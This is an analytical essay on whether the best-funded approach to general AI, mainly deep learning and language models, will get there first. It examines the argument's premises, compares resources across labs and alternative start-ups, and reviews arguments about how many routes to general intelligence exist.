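# Will the best-resourced approach produce general AI first? The argument and its conditions

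## The argument and where it comes from

The resource argument is that there are probably many ways to build general AI, so the approach with the most money, people and computing power will probably get there first, provided that it can get there at all.

Suppose several crews are drilling for water in the same valley, each in its own field. If there is water under most of the fields, the crew with the biggest rig and the most workers will probably reach it first. But if that crew's field is dry, it won't find water there, whatever its equipment.

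Forecasters and AI safety researchers rely on this reasoning when they assume that the first general AI will resemble the large neural networks that now attract most of the money, including the language models behind chatbots. If the assumption is wrong and the first general AI is, say, a simulated human brain, someone who spent five years learning how to supervise language models may have wasted most of that time.

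*General AI*, often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), here means an AI system, or a set of systems, that can do almost all the economically valuable cognitive work that people do. Since a set of systems counts, a company that covers this work with fifty specialised programs has built general AI, as has one that covers it with a single model. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, use a slightly stricter definition, which requires the system to at least match any human on almost every economically valuable cognitive task.

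A *route* is a way of building general AI that would work, whether or not anyone pursues it. An *approach* is a research programme that people pursue. There may be routes nobody has thought of, and some active approaches may not lead to general AI. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks by adjusting their connections a little at a time, is an approach. So is whole brain emulation, the attempt to scan a human brain and run a copy of it in software.

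The *resources* of an approach are the money, researchers, computing power, data and supporting tools that people devote to it. An approach is *viable* if it could produce general AI in principle, given enough resources and time, even if it needed a computer the size of the Moon.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many routes to general AI exist.
2. Among viable approaches, more resources mean a better chance of being first.
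3. The best-resourced approach is viable.
4. Its lead in resources will last long enough, which is to say until someone builds general AI.

Conclusion: the best-resourced approach will probably produce the first general AI.

If premise 1 is false and only one or two routes exist, the best-resourced approach may well not be on either, and the size of its budget gives little reason to think otherwise. If premise 2 is false, extra money doesn't improve an approach's chances, as might happen if general AI depends on a single insight that anyone could have. If premise 3 is false, the best-resourced approach cannot produce general AI first, however far ahead it is. If premise 4 is false, some other approach will have the most resources by the time it matters, so the argument gives no reason to expect general AI to resemble today's systems.

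Premise 1 makes premise 3 easier to believe. Nobody knows for certain that the best-resourced approach is viable, but the more ways there are of building general AI, the more likely it is that a large research programme is pursuing one of them. Premise 1 can still look redundant because, if premise 3 is true, the leader's best case is a world with only one route, where everyone trying something different is trying something that cannot work. More routes make the leader's approach more likely to be viable, but they also mean more competitors that could beat it.

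### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The word "probably" in the conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that the best-resourced approach is more likely to win than any other approach, or that it has a better than even chance of winning. People also confuse either reading with the separate claim that general AI is coming soon.

Suppose, for illustration, that somebody will eventually build general AI, and that the best-resourced approach has a 40% chance of being first while three rivals have 20% each. The best-resourced approach is the most likely to be first, but there is a 60% chance that one of its rivals will be. A safety researcher who can study only one kind of system should still pick the leader's, other things being equal. But the first general AI will probably come from the leading approach only if that approach's chance exceeds the combined chance of all its rivals. Premise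 2 alone does not establish this, because it covers only whether more resources help, not how much.

The argument is meant to support both of these claims about which approach will be first, but it has no bearing on when general AI will arrive. With the same invented proportions, if the four approaches together have a 10% chance of success in any given year, the average wait is ten years. If that chance is 1%, the average wait is a hundred years, but the leader still has a 40% chance of being first. Someone can therefore accept the resource argument and not expect general AI until the next century.

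The opposite combination is also consistent. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), on his blog *Astral Codex Ten*, Scott Alexander argues that general AI could arrive soon even if language models can never become it. He applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has, to the gap between breakthroughs. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects a wait of about sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five.

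This is a crude forecasting method, since each number is based on a single gap, and it forecasts a new paradigm rather than general AI itself. On the second problem, Alexander thinks that most of the time between the transformer and ChatGPT was spent scaling up, and that this scaling has now happened, so a leading laboratory that believed in a new idea could quickly give it enough computing power. If he is right, premise 4 is more fragile than the size of today's investments suggests, because the resource argument is about approaches, and a company can switch approaches and keep its data centres.

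### The 2018 discussion

The resource argument has no famous founding paper. A probable early statement is a two-sentence passage in a blog post by Victoria Krakovna, *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, from 2018. (Schaefer (2018), in *AI and safety*, passed the post's web address to a mailing list on 9 November of that year, and the address includes the date 1 November.)

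Krakovna was writing up a session that she and Jan Leike, both then safety researchers at DeepMind, had run at EA Global London, a conference of the effective altruism movement. Part of the session covered whether safety research on current machine learning would still apply to much more advanced systems. Paul Christiano had argued for working on current methods because general AI might need no qualitatively new ideas about intelligence. Jon Gauthier, in *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, had warned of a "paradigmatic gap" that could make today's safety work as useless as a plan to clear horse manure from cities about to fill with cars.

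Gauthier had listed nine working assumptions of machine learning that might not last. Among them were that engineers train a system before deploying it, that the system chooses from a fixed menu of separate actions, and that it learns by small adjustments to its parameters. Krakovna and Leike gave each assumption two scores from 1 to 10, one for how much safety work relies on it and one for how likely it is to hold for general AI. They would have been very surprised to see general AI outside the framework of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts in an environment and receives a reward signal. The menu of separate actions was the only assumption they relied on strongly without strongly expecting it to hold. Krakovna describes the scores as quick intuitive judgements.

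Leike also replied to the horse analogy by arguing that someone in the carriage era could have imagined super-fast horses and worked out the safety measures they would need, such as highways without pedestrians. So some plans made for an exaggerated version of the present might still be useful after the technology changes.

Krakovna credits the point to someone she names only as Vishal, presumably a member of the audience, and introduces it as "a general argument for the current assumptions holding up". Given many ways to build general AI, the approaches that have "a lot of resources and effort behind them are more likely to succeed". She adds a condition in brackets, "assuming that the approach in question could produce general AI in principle". She then moves to another topic without developing the point or saying whether she and Leike accepted it.

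Vishal's claim is weaker than the four-premise version. It was about succeeding, and several approaches can succeed while only one can be first. It also referred to well-resourced approaches in the plural, so it does not identify a winner if two or three of them have a lot of money. The claim includes premise 1 as its "if" clause and premise 3 in brackets. Premise 4 is missing, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to mention or because nobody in the room was thinking about where the money would be in twenty years.

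Vishal's use of the point also goes further than the point itself, because an approach can win while dropping several of its working assumptions. A deep learning system that kept learning after its release would still be deep learning, but it would no longer have the division between training and deployment, which is the first item on Gauthier's list. A good argument for deep learning therefore gives weaker support to the full set of nine assumptions.

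The idea is simple enough that other people had probably thought of it before 2018. It did not attract much attention as an argument in its own right. When Cottier and Shah mapped the field's main disagreements in 2019, they listed Krakovna's post only as related reading for the question of whether machine learning scales to general AI.

### Forecasters and dissenters

It is much easier to find people who agree with the conclusion than a statement of the argument. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 267 forecasters had answered Matthew Barnett's question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* by about October 2024. Their median answer was 95% and their mean 84.8%, so a minority must have given much lower figures. Another of his questions, *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, is about his bet with Hanson, an economist, over whether emulated brains or general AI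 built from scratch will come first. Hanson bet on emulation, and 71 forecasters gave him a 3% chance of winning in an undated reading.

These numbers come without reasons. Some forecasters may have looked at budgets, and others may have used a chatbot and been impressed. Budgets cannot be the only basis for a 95% forecast. Anyone who is 95% sure that an approach will win must be at least that sure that it is viable, and the resource argument assumes viability.

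The experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) came closer to making the argument itself. The survey was about digital minds, computer systems with experiences of their own, rather than general AI. The experts expected machine learning to produce digital minds before brain emulation, partly because machine learning systems already exist and people are actively developing them. They expected emulation in the distant future, if at all. One respondent said that parts of the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, had failed to deliver on their ambitious goals.

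The Human Brain Project did not lack funds, so its example is a reason to be careful with premise 2. The experts also thought that AI could speed up work on emulation. If it does, some of the money spent on machine learning will also help a rival approach.

Confidence in a single approach is fairly recent. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. The experts could choose several. Cognitive science got 47.9%, artificial neural networks 39.6%, and methods that nobody yet knew 32.5%. Whole brain emulation got 46% among respondents from conferences on general AI and 0% in the group of highly cited AI researchers. Experts could choose an approach as a contributor without expecting it to succeed first, so comparing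 these percentages with the 95% doesn't show that opinion changed. Still, they show no sign of the near-consensus that came a decade later.

Jeff Clune, a machine learning researcher, disagrees more directly. In *AI-GAs* (2019) he describes three paths to general AI and accepts that most funding goes to what he calls the manual path, where researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and hope that somebody will put them together. He nevertheless considers it very uncertain which path will be fastest. He promotes an "AI-generating algorithm", an outer search process, as wasteful as evolution was, that produces efficient learners. His main evidence is that in machine learning, learned components keep replacing hand-designed ones. If this continues, a poorly funded approach that relies on learning could overtake a well-funded one that relies on design by hand.

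Clune concedes that over a short period, the fastest way to a decent solution probably involves a lot of built-in human knowledge, except where researchers already know how to learn the solution. He also expects many discoveries from his own path to carry over to the manual one. In that case, researchers on the better-resourced manual path could adopt the best ideas from his path and reach general AI with them. Whether the manual path had then won would depend on what one counts as part of it.

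## What counts as one approach, and how its resources are measured

Most approaches to general AI have boundaries as unclear as those of Clune's paths. This is a problem for the resource argument, because dividing the field into approaches differently can change which one has the most resources.

### One set of budgets, several leaders

Suppose all the work towards general AI uses 100 units of resources, with 60 going to language models and 40 to everything else. Language models lead. But if we divide language models into four variants with 15 units each, perhaps by how they store memories, and group all their rivals together as "alternatives", the alternatives lead with 40, even though no money or people have moved.

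Splitting both sides seems fairer than splitting only one, but it doesn't settle which approach has the most resources. If the rivals are two research programmes with 20 units each, either one has more than any variant of the language model. If they are eight programmes with 5 units each, the four language model variants tie for the most.

People who write about the field divide it into many approaches. *Shots on Goal*, an undated essay on a personal website, lists twelve paths to general AI and names most of them after a researcher. It describes one path as a tweak of another. Both use language models, but the tweak relies more on generating many candidate answers and having a checker pick the good ones. Six of the twelve put a neural network at the centre, and at least two more use one as a component. A reader could count this list as twelve modest approaches, or as one huge approach and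 a few small ones. The MTAIR project, an attempt to map the arguments about AI risk, has its own list of pathways.

### Safe but vague, or precise but doubtful

Defining an approach broadly makes the conclusion of the resource argument more likely to be true. Every system built with today's architecture and training recipe is also a deep learning system, so the first general AI is at least as likely to be a deep learning system as to be one built with that architecture and recipe. The claim that the first general AI will run on computers is even more likely to be true, but it is too broad to be useful.

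"Deep learning, broadly" is better than that, but it leaves a lot open. Someone who prepares for it knows that the system will contain a large network whose connections nobody set by hand, but not whether it will learn from text, keep learning after release, or write out its reasoning in words a supervisor can read.

Defining the approach as "today's architecture and training recipe" makes the prediction much more informative. The phrase means a transformer that first learns to predict text and then improves through reinforcement learning. A researcher could base detailed plans on this prediction, but a single successful change to the architecture would make it false.

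*Current deep learning* lies between the two. It covers large neural networks trained by gradient descent (repeated small adjustments), including today's language models with reinforcement learning, plus ordinary improvements. There is some room for dispute about what counts as "ordinary". Enabling a model to process longer documents is an ordinary improvement, but enabling it to keep learning indefinitely might not be.

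The Metaculus forecasters' median of 95% was for the broad claim, so anyone who cites it to justify a plan for supervising chatbots needs a further argument that the first general AI will be similar enough to a chatbot for the plan to work.

### Dividing by the property one wants to predict

A better way to divide the field is to start from the decision that depends on the answer. Someone who wants to know whether the first general AI will have a certain property should group all the approaches that would give it that property. For example, a researcher who studies the internal activity of neural networks should group all approaches that would produce a large neural network. A researcher who monitors written reasoning needs a smaller group.

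This removes the puzzle about the four variants, because it no longer matters which approach counts as the leader. Suppose, for simplicity, that each approach's chance of being first equals its share of the 100 units. The chance that the first general AI is a language model is then 60%, whether language models count as one approach or as four with 15% each. If half of the rivals' 40 units also go to large neural networks, the chance that the first general AI is a large neural network is 80%.

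Premise 2 links an approach's resources to its chances, which makes sense only if work in one part of the approach helps the rest. A cheaper way to train one language model will probably help with the other three variants. It may do nothing for a rival kind of neural network, even though someone who studies network internals would group the two together. So there are two steps, each with its own grouping. The first is to estimate each approach's chances by pooling the resources of people who can use each other's results. The second is to predict a property by adding up the chances of all the approaches that share it.

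Some systems that combine approaches are hard to classify. One example is a neural network that calls a symbolic prover, a program that derives conclusions by explicit rules of logic. If the network decides what to prove and what to do with the result, someone worried about decisions that nobody can inspect would class the system as deep learning with an added tool, but someone who wants to know whether its answers will come with proofs would class it as symbolic. In other systems, a symbolic search program uses hints from a network. *Shots on Goal* has separate entries for language models with proof checkers and for program search with neural hints, although the parts are much the same. For most purposes, the classification should depend on which part makes the decisions.

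A *world model* is a system that learns to predict how a situation will change, especially in response to actions. It counts as current deep learning if it is a large network trained by gradient descent, but it does not count as a language model. A safety method that depends on reading a chain of reasoning in English might not work on it at all.

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward method, another entry in *Shots on Goal*, is harder to classify. Each layer of the network learns by its own local rule, without the error signal that normally passes back through all the layers. Tools for looking inside trained networks might still work on a network trained this way, but a theory about what ordinary training tends to produce might not apply to it.

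A drawback of this test is that "Which approach has the most resources?" no longer has a single answer. People also need to name the property in advance. Otherwise they can wait until a system succeeds, find a neural network somewhere inside it, and claim that deep learning was first.

### Five ways of counting

Once the groups are fixed, there are several obvious ways to measure their resources: spending, computing power, number of researchers and papers, and accumulated tools. These measures can give very different results.

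The size of AMI Labs, the company Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, depends on whether it is measured by money or staff. It raised about a billion dollars but started with about a dozen employees, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. That funding made it one of the larger new ventures in AI, though it had fewer people than many university departments.

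Counting papers tends to favour academic approaches, since a company that keeps its methods secret adds nothing to the count. Measuring computing power favours approaches that need a lot of it. Someone with a brilliant idea for simulating reasoning that needs little computing power would score low without lacking anything important. Measuring data has the same weakness, because a vast collection of text is a great asset for language models but almost irrelevant to an approach that tries to do without human examples.

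Spending has the advantage of covering both chips and salaries, but it can exaggerate a leader's advantage because much of it goes on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their spending on research computing. The final training run, which produces the released model, took 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A competitor that learns the results can skip some of those experiments, so the leader's spending can also help its followers, though Denain and Wu found only weak evidence of such savings in the three companies.

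That finding also makes it harder to say how much money supports the current approach, because a laboratory that tests a replacement for the transformer pays for the experiment from the same research budget that funds its work on transformers.

Accumulated tools are the hardest resource to price. Decades of work on deep learning have produced software, specialised chips and trained engineers, and a new approach based on neural networks can use most of these from the start. Brain emulation also needs other equipment, such as brain scanners.

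### Stocks and flows

Tools and money in the bank are *stocks*, things that exist at a given moment. Annual spending is a *flow*, an amount per unit of time. People often compare one company's bank balance with another's annual spending, which treats a stock and a flow as if they were the same kind of quantity.

The share prospectus of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows the difference. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026 and had spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the previous six months. At that rate, its reserves would cover about seven years of computing. But Anthropic has signed contracts for much more capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the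 five largest would together cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. At that rate, the reserves would last about fifteen months.

Both kinds of figure matter to the resource argument. Spending over the next year affects the chance of success in that year. Stocks and long contracts are better evidence of whether a lead will last (premise 4).

### From data centres to research

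The largest numbers in the news are plans for *capital spending*, mostly on data centres and the chips inside them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 30 October 2026) put the combined plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft for the year at $720–740 billion, including $220 billion from Amazon and $195–205 billion from Google. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) gives a slightly higher total. The two articles differ on whether Microsoft kept its forecast or cut it by $5 billion, which is less than 1% of the total.

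Only part of the amount should count as money for building general AI, because much of the equipment serves cloud customers or is used to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Adding the rent that AI companies pay to the cost of the data centres they rent would count the same chips twice.

It is better to start with who uses the chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of five leading developers at the end of 2025 in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The estimates are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1 million to 2.5 million.

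These central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a reference figure of 16 million for all AI chips operating worldwide at the same date. The five developers therefore used roughly 38% of the total, and only part of that went to research and training. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI split its computing power about equally between research and serving users in 2025.

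Research had a larger share at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving paying customers took 27% of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and that at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If the research share at all five developers lay between OpenAI's half and Anthropic's two thirds, their research and training would have used roughly a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI computing power. This is a rough estimate, because it combines figures from two years and nobody outside the companies knows the split at the other three.

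Company accounts give a different measure of resources. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development that year, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. Its "cost of revenue", probably mostly the cost of running models for customers, was $7.5 billion. The figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026), he says that the *Financial Times* independently verified them.

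Research has a far larger share in these accounts than in Epoch AI's equal split. They could both be right, because research and development spending includes salaries as well as chips. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at about $5 billion, which would leave more than a third of that year's research budget for other expenses. OpenAI may also record some of the cost of serving free users under another heading, such as marketing.

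Even a perfect account of research spending would not show what the research was for. OpenAI's budget included work on Sora, a video model that it shut down in 2026. Meta's recommendation systems, including Instagram's, use large transformers, so grouping by architecture would count them as the same approach, although nobody expects them to become general AI. Epoch AI acknowledges this difficulty in its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which does not define which uses of computing power count as "frontier AI".

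### Money for the alternatives

Several well-known researchers have raised money explicitly to pursue alternatives to bigger language models. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs announced its first funding round, of $1.03 billion, in March 2026. LeCun has called language models a "dead end" for truly intelligent systems, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun's Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* traces the company's method to JEPA, an architecture LeCun introduced in 2022. A JEPA system turns what it observes into a compressed internal description and learns to predict other parts of that description, such as what comes next, rather than every pixel or word.

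David Silver, who helped create DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 for his London company Ineffable Intelligence. He wants to build agents that learn by trial and error in simulated environments, and he compares human data to a fossil fuel in City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, these agents would keep adapting for months or years. That would set them apart from today's language models, even though both use neural networks.

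Observer mentions two more companies that work on world models: World Labs, which raised $1 billion in February 2026, and General Intuition, which raised $134 million in October 2025. Together the four rounds come to about $3.3 billion.

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about 37 times the four start-ups' combined total. It spent nearly six times that total on research and development in 2025 alone. The start-ups will presumably spread their money over several years. If they spent it evenly over three, an invented but plausible period, OpenAI's 2025 research and development spending would be almost 18 times their yearly spending. So although a four-way split was enough to remove language models from first place in the example with 100 units, it would not be enough here, because a single language model developer outspends all four start-ups combined.

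The list is incomplete. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence to explore new approaches, and the large labs may be testing their own alternatives. But the missing ventures would have to be enormous to change the ranking.

The same is true of *neurosymbolic* work, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or programs, including the work at François Chollet's company, Ndea. It is also true of neuromorphic computing, which uses chips that imitate the brain's neurons, and of whole brain emulation. Some of the money for these fields is hard to separate from ordinary neuroscience or chip design, so a precise total would mean little. Together, these fields would need more than $19 billion a year to match OpenAI's research budget for 2025. AMI's $1.03 billion round was the largest of its kind in Europe at the time, and an effort nineteen times that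 size would be hard to overlook.

Most of the money raised for alternatives still goes to deep learning. AMI's systems are neural networks. Ineffable uses the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, and those systems trained neural networks by gradient descent. The alternatives look like this when one groups them by two properties that a safety researcher might care about:

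| Approach | Does it rely on gradient descent? | Does it learn mainly from human text? |
|---|---|---|
| Today's language models | Yes | Yes, at first |
| AMI's world models | Yes | No |
| Ineffable's trial-and-error agents | Yes | No |
| Chollet's program synthesis | Partly: a network guides a search for programs | No |
| Neuromorphic computing | Depends on the learning method | Depends on the system |
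| Whole brain emulation | No | No |

AMI and Ineffable belong on the leader's side if approaches are grouped by the first property, but grouping by the second makes them rivals with a small fraction of the leader's money.

The rivals can also use much of the leader's equipment. Adshead (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that Ineffable will rent Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips from Google. Google, which has a leading language model laboratory, is also an investor in Ineffable, so it has a stake in a rival approach. The size of such investments is a separate question from whether they are evidence that an approach is promising. But if Ineffable's method started to work, Google would already have the chips to scale it up.

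## Whether there are many routes to general AI

Google's chips will help Ineffable win only if trial-and-error learning is a route to general AI, and nobody knows how many of today's approaches are routes to it. Premise 1 is that there are many routes. For the resource argument, these must be *practicable* routes, which would work with the money and time that someone could actually have. Without that restriction, the premise is easy to satisfy. Theorists have described algorithms, such as AIXI, that would in principle solve any problem a general AI could, given unlimited computing power, and anyone can produce another by adding a useless step to one of these.

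### Reasons to expect many routes

Different mechanisms can do the same job. A clock can keep time with a pendulum, a spring or a quartz crystal. Pelczar argues in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition* that an artefact could have an intelligent mind if its input-output architecture were comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supported it. The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano similarly argued in a 2025 article for The Transmitter that AI will probably continue to succeed even as it moves further from neuroscience. The article's title says that the brain holds "no exclusive rights" on how to create intelligence.

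Pelczar's argument is about what would qualify as an intelligent mind once somebody had built it. If he is right, a machine doesn't have to work like a brain to qualify, but that doesn't mean people could find and afford another mechanism.

Evolution seems to offer better evidence. Natural selection produced human intelligence without aiming at it, by keeping small changes that helped animals reproduce. If a process with no foresight produced it, there may be many routes, and engineers looking for one should have an easier time. The MTAIR project suggests several ways engineers could outpace evolution. They could choose the size of a simulated population, select directly for intelligence, and end each simulated life after a short test.

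Richard Ngo (2020) argues in *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* that human evolution shows that a route to general intelligence exists, but not how common such routes are. His reason is that only intelligent creatures can ask how they came to be intelligent, so they will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it failed to do so on a billion similar ones.

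Ngo suggests a thought experiment that avoids some of the difficulty. An animal species is given as many neurons as a human has, and the larger brain adds no weight and needs no energy. The brain then evolves for a hundred million years while the body stays the same. Ngo expects that most species would become better at what they already do but would never discover scientific laws. Some are too solitary to need language, and others lack limbs that could use complex tools. He admits that the test doesn't completely avoid the original difficulty, because some species, such as chimpanzees, share most of the history that led to humans.

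Machines also provide some evidence, because different methods have reached similar skill on the same tasks. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching through huge numbers of positions and scoring them with human-written rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to score positions by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human. In language, both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, can learn to predict text. But Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, points out that their performance scales differently with computing power. One method may need far more computing power than another to do the same job, so only one of them may be practical.

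There are at least two routes to excellent chess, but the chess example is also weak evidence about how many routes lead to general AI. People once thought that playing chess well would require general intelligence, and they later had similar hopes for Go and the video game StarCraft. Ngo notes that each time, researchers got a system that was good at the game and at little else.

### Reasons to expect few

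The human brain is the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. A single example shows that at least one route exists, but it isn't evidence that there are few. With only one example, anyone who claims there are many routes has to rely on indirect arguments like those above.

Researchers disagree about how the brain produces intelligence, and *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two views. In one, the brain is a messy collection of mechanisms that evolved for separate purposes. In the other, most of it runs a single general learning algorithm, an idea that goes back to Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has much the same structure throughout. If the first view is right, engineers might be able to assemble a different collection that works just as well. If the second is right, general AI could depend on finding that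 one algorithm, though others might also work.

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that general intelligence rests on a single principle. He believes a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. He offers two analogies. A set of rules for manipulating data is *Turing-complete* if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, and a set that falls just short is not Turing-complete. In probability theory, a few simple requirements for sensible reasoning determine the rules that any correct reasoner must follow.

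He then argues, roughly, that the world is far too big to fit inside any mind, so a mind must work with summaries. For example, a chess player thinks about a strategy rather than every move, and an economist about a market rather than every trader. These summaries follow their own rules, which may differ from the rules for their parts, and nobody can know in advance what the next set of rules will look like. A mind that can cope with any environment must therefore be able to model anything. Humans can do this, at least with pen and paper, so he concludes that any other general intelligence would have to be general in the same sense.

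A commenter on Ruthenis's essay replies that there may be no such property. Playing strategic games, planning and using language all once seemed to require a core of generality, but engineers managed each of them without finding one. The commenter adds that even if there is a threshold, it could be very low, as it is for Turing-completeness, which a computer with only one kind of instruction can have. The commenter suggests that the neural networks of 1995 may already have crossed it. Ruthenis answers that without true generality, the world would be harder to understand. For example, we would see octopuses carrying out successful plans that no human could follow, but people can usually work out what an animal is doing and why.

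Even if Ruthenis is right about the principle, it doesn't follow that there are few routes to general AI. Laptops, mechanical computers and some simple grids of coloured squares are all Turing-complete (given enough memory), though they were built in completely different ways. Ruthenis allows that language models might reach full generality "in the limit", but thinks this may be a ruinously inefficient route. His view therefore leaves open how many routes are possible, while giving some reason to think that few are practicable.

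Byrnes is more specific about which route works. He expects general AI to come from a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack. His evidence is again the brain, whose design has to fit into a fairly small genome. Not much evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, yet the same design has produced farming, science and rockets. He thinks a machine that used this core could learn everything it needed on something like a single gaming graphics card.

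One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* points out that evolution only makes small changes, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separately useful parts. Early versions of a brain-like AI should then work a little, and researchers might combine them with language models. Another commenter objects that engineers may not find the parts in the order evolution did. For example, someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though the earlier engines it developed from all ran.

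These arguments don't settle how many workable routes there are. The arguments for many routes mostly show that there could be more than one, and those for few mostly show that the brain's route might be simple.

### Number and proportion

The resource argument requires that a high proportion of the approaches people pursue are viable, however many viable approaches there are. In the valley example from the start, the biggest crew was a good bet because most of the fields had water under them. It would have been a much worse bet if only a thousand fields in a million had water.

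Suppose, for illustration, that people pursue five approaches, each with an independent 20% chance of being viable. The chance that none is viable is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one is viable is about 67%. If we then learn that at least one is viable, but not which, the chance for any particular approach, such as the best-resourced one, rises from 20% to 20/67, or about 30%, which means it is still probably not viable.

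If twenty independent approaches each have a 20% chance of being viable, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. Learning that at least one is viable therefore barely changes the chance for any particular one, which remains about 20%. The extra approaches make general AI more likely without improving the leading approach's chance of being viable.

The approaches' chances are probably not independent. If intelligence is easier to build than it looks, several approaches are more likely to be viable. In the most extreme case, either all of them are viable or none are, so the chance that at least one is viable is only 20%, however many there are. In a milder case, intelligence is equally likely to be easy to build, which gives each approach a 35% chance, or hard, which gives each 5%. The average is still 20%.

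| Invented case, with a 20% chance for each approach | Chance that at least one is viable | Chance that a particular one is viable, if at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| Five approaches, independent | 67% | 30% |
| Twenty approaches, independent | 99% | 20% |
| Five approaches, easy or hard world | 56% | 36% |
| Any number, all stand or fall together | 20% | 100% |

The resource argument is stronger if the approaches tend to succeed or fail together. The argument is about which approach will produce general AI first, so it assumes that at least one of them works. The more the approaches have in common, the more this assumption raises the chance that the best-resourced one works.

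The leading approach's chance could be higher than these figures for two reasons. People don't choose approaches at random, so the proportion of viable ones should be higher among approaches that experts take seriously than among all conceivable ones. There may also be direct evidence about the leading approach, which would matter more than any average.

Ngo's paper is also about a proportion, in this case of the environments in which machine learning systems could be trained. An *environment* is the tasks or data a system learns from, and it partly determines what the trained system can do. Training improves a system in small steps, and it can get stuck when a narrow skill works well and every small change makes things worse. The *hard paths hypothesis* is that environments that lead straightforwardly to general intelligence are rare, and the *easy paths hypothesis* is that there are many.

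Ngo doesn't claim to know which is true, but he thinks the hard paths hypothesis is plausible enough to push forecasts of general AI later. In the comments on his post, he agrees that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, made the choice of environment look less important than he had thought, because GPT-3 learned a wide range of human concepts from ordinary text that nobody had designed to teach them.

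### The MTAIR model

The MTAIR project tried to put questions like these into a single model, which it described in 2021. A later summary, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), explains that the model grew out of Cottier and Shah's map of disagreements and that users can enter their own probabilities. The version from 2021 divides the ways of reaching general AI into seven kinds, each of which needs enough computing power and something else:

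| Kind of method | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms, including simulated evolution | An environment that favours general intelligence |
| Current deep learning plus ordinary improvements | Enough data of the right kind |
| Hybrids of statistical and symbolic AI | Symbolic software that works with the learned parts |
| Cognitive science approach | An understanding of how people think and learn |
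| Whole brain emulation, or simulation of a generic brain | Brain scanners, neuroscience, a virtual or robotic body, and legal and social acceptance |
| Neuromorphic AI | Knowledge of the brain's low-level processes |
| Other methods | An idea that nobody has had yet |

The model uses five comparisons to estimate how much computing power the methods need. One is with all the computation that took place during evolution from the first nervous systems to humans, and another is with the computation a single brain does between birth and adulthood. The other three start from the size of the human genome, the size of a neural network comparable to the brain, and the trend in deep learning's results. The first two amounts differ enormously, so the estimate depends heavily on which comparison one trusts.

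A method succeeds once all its requirements are met, and general AI arrives when the first method succeeds. Byrnes has made the same point about the route he favours. If there are many paths, he says, general AI will take as long as the shortest one, so a forecast for any single path gives only the latest date to expect.

The model's developers acknowledge that their rule can bias the date in either direction. Taking the earliest of several uncertain dates tends to make it too early, because this selects the method the forecaster was most optimistic about. Taking the latest of several requirements tends to make it too late. The developers don't know which bias is larger and don't correct for either.

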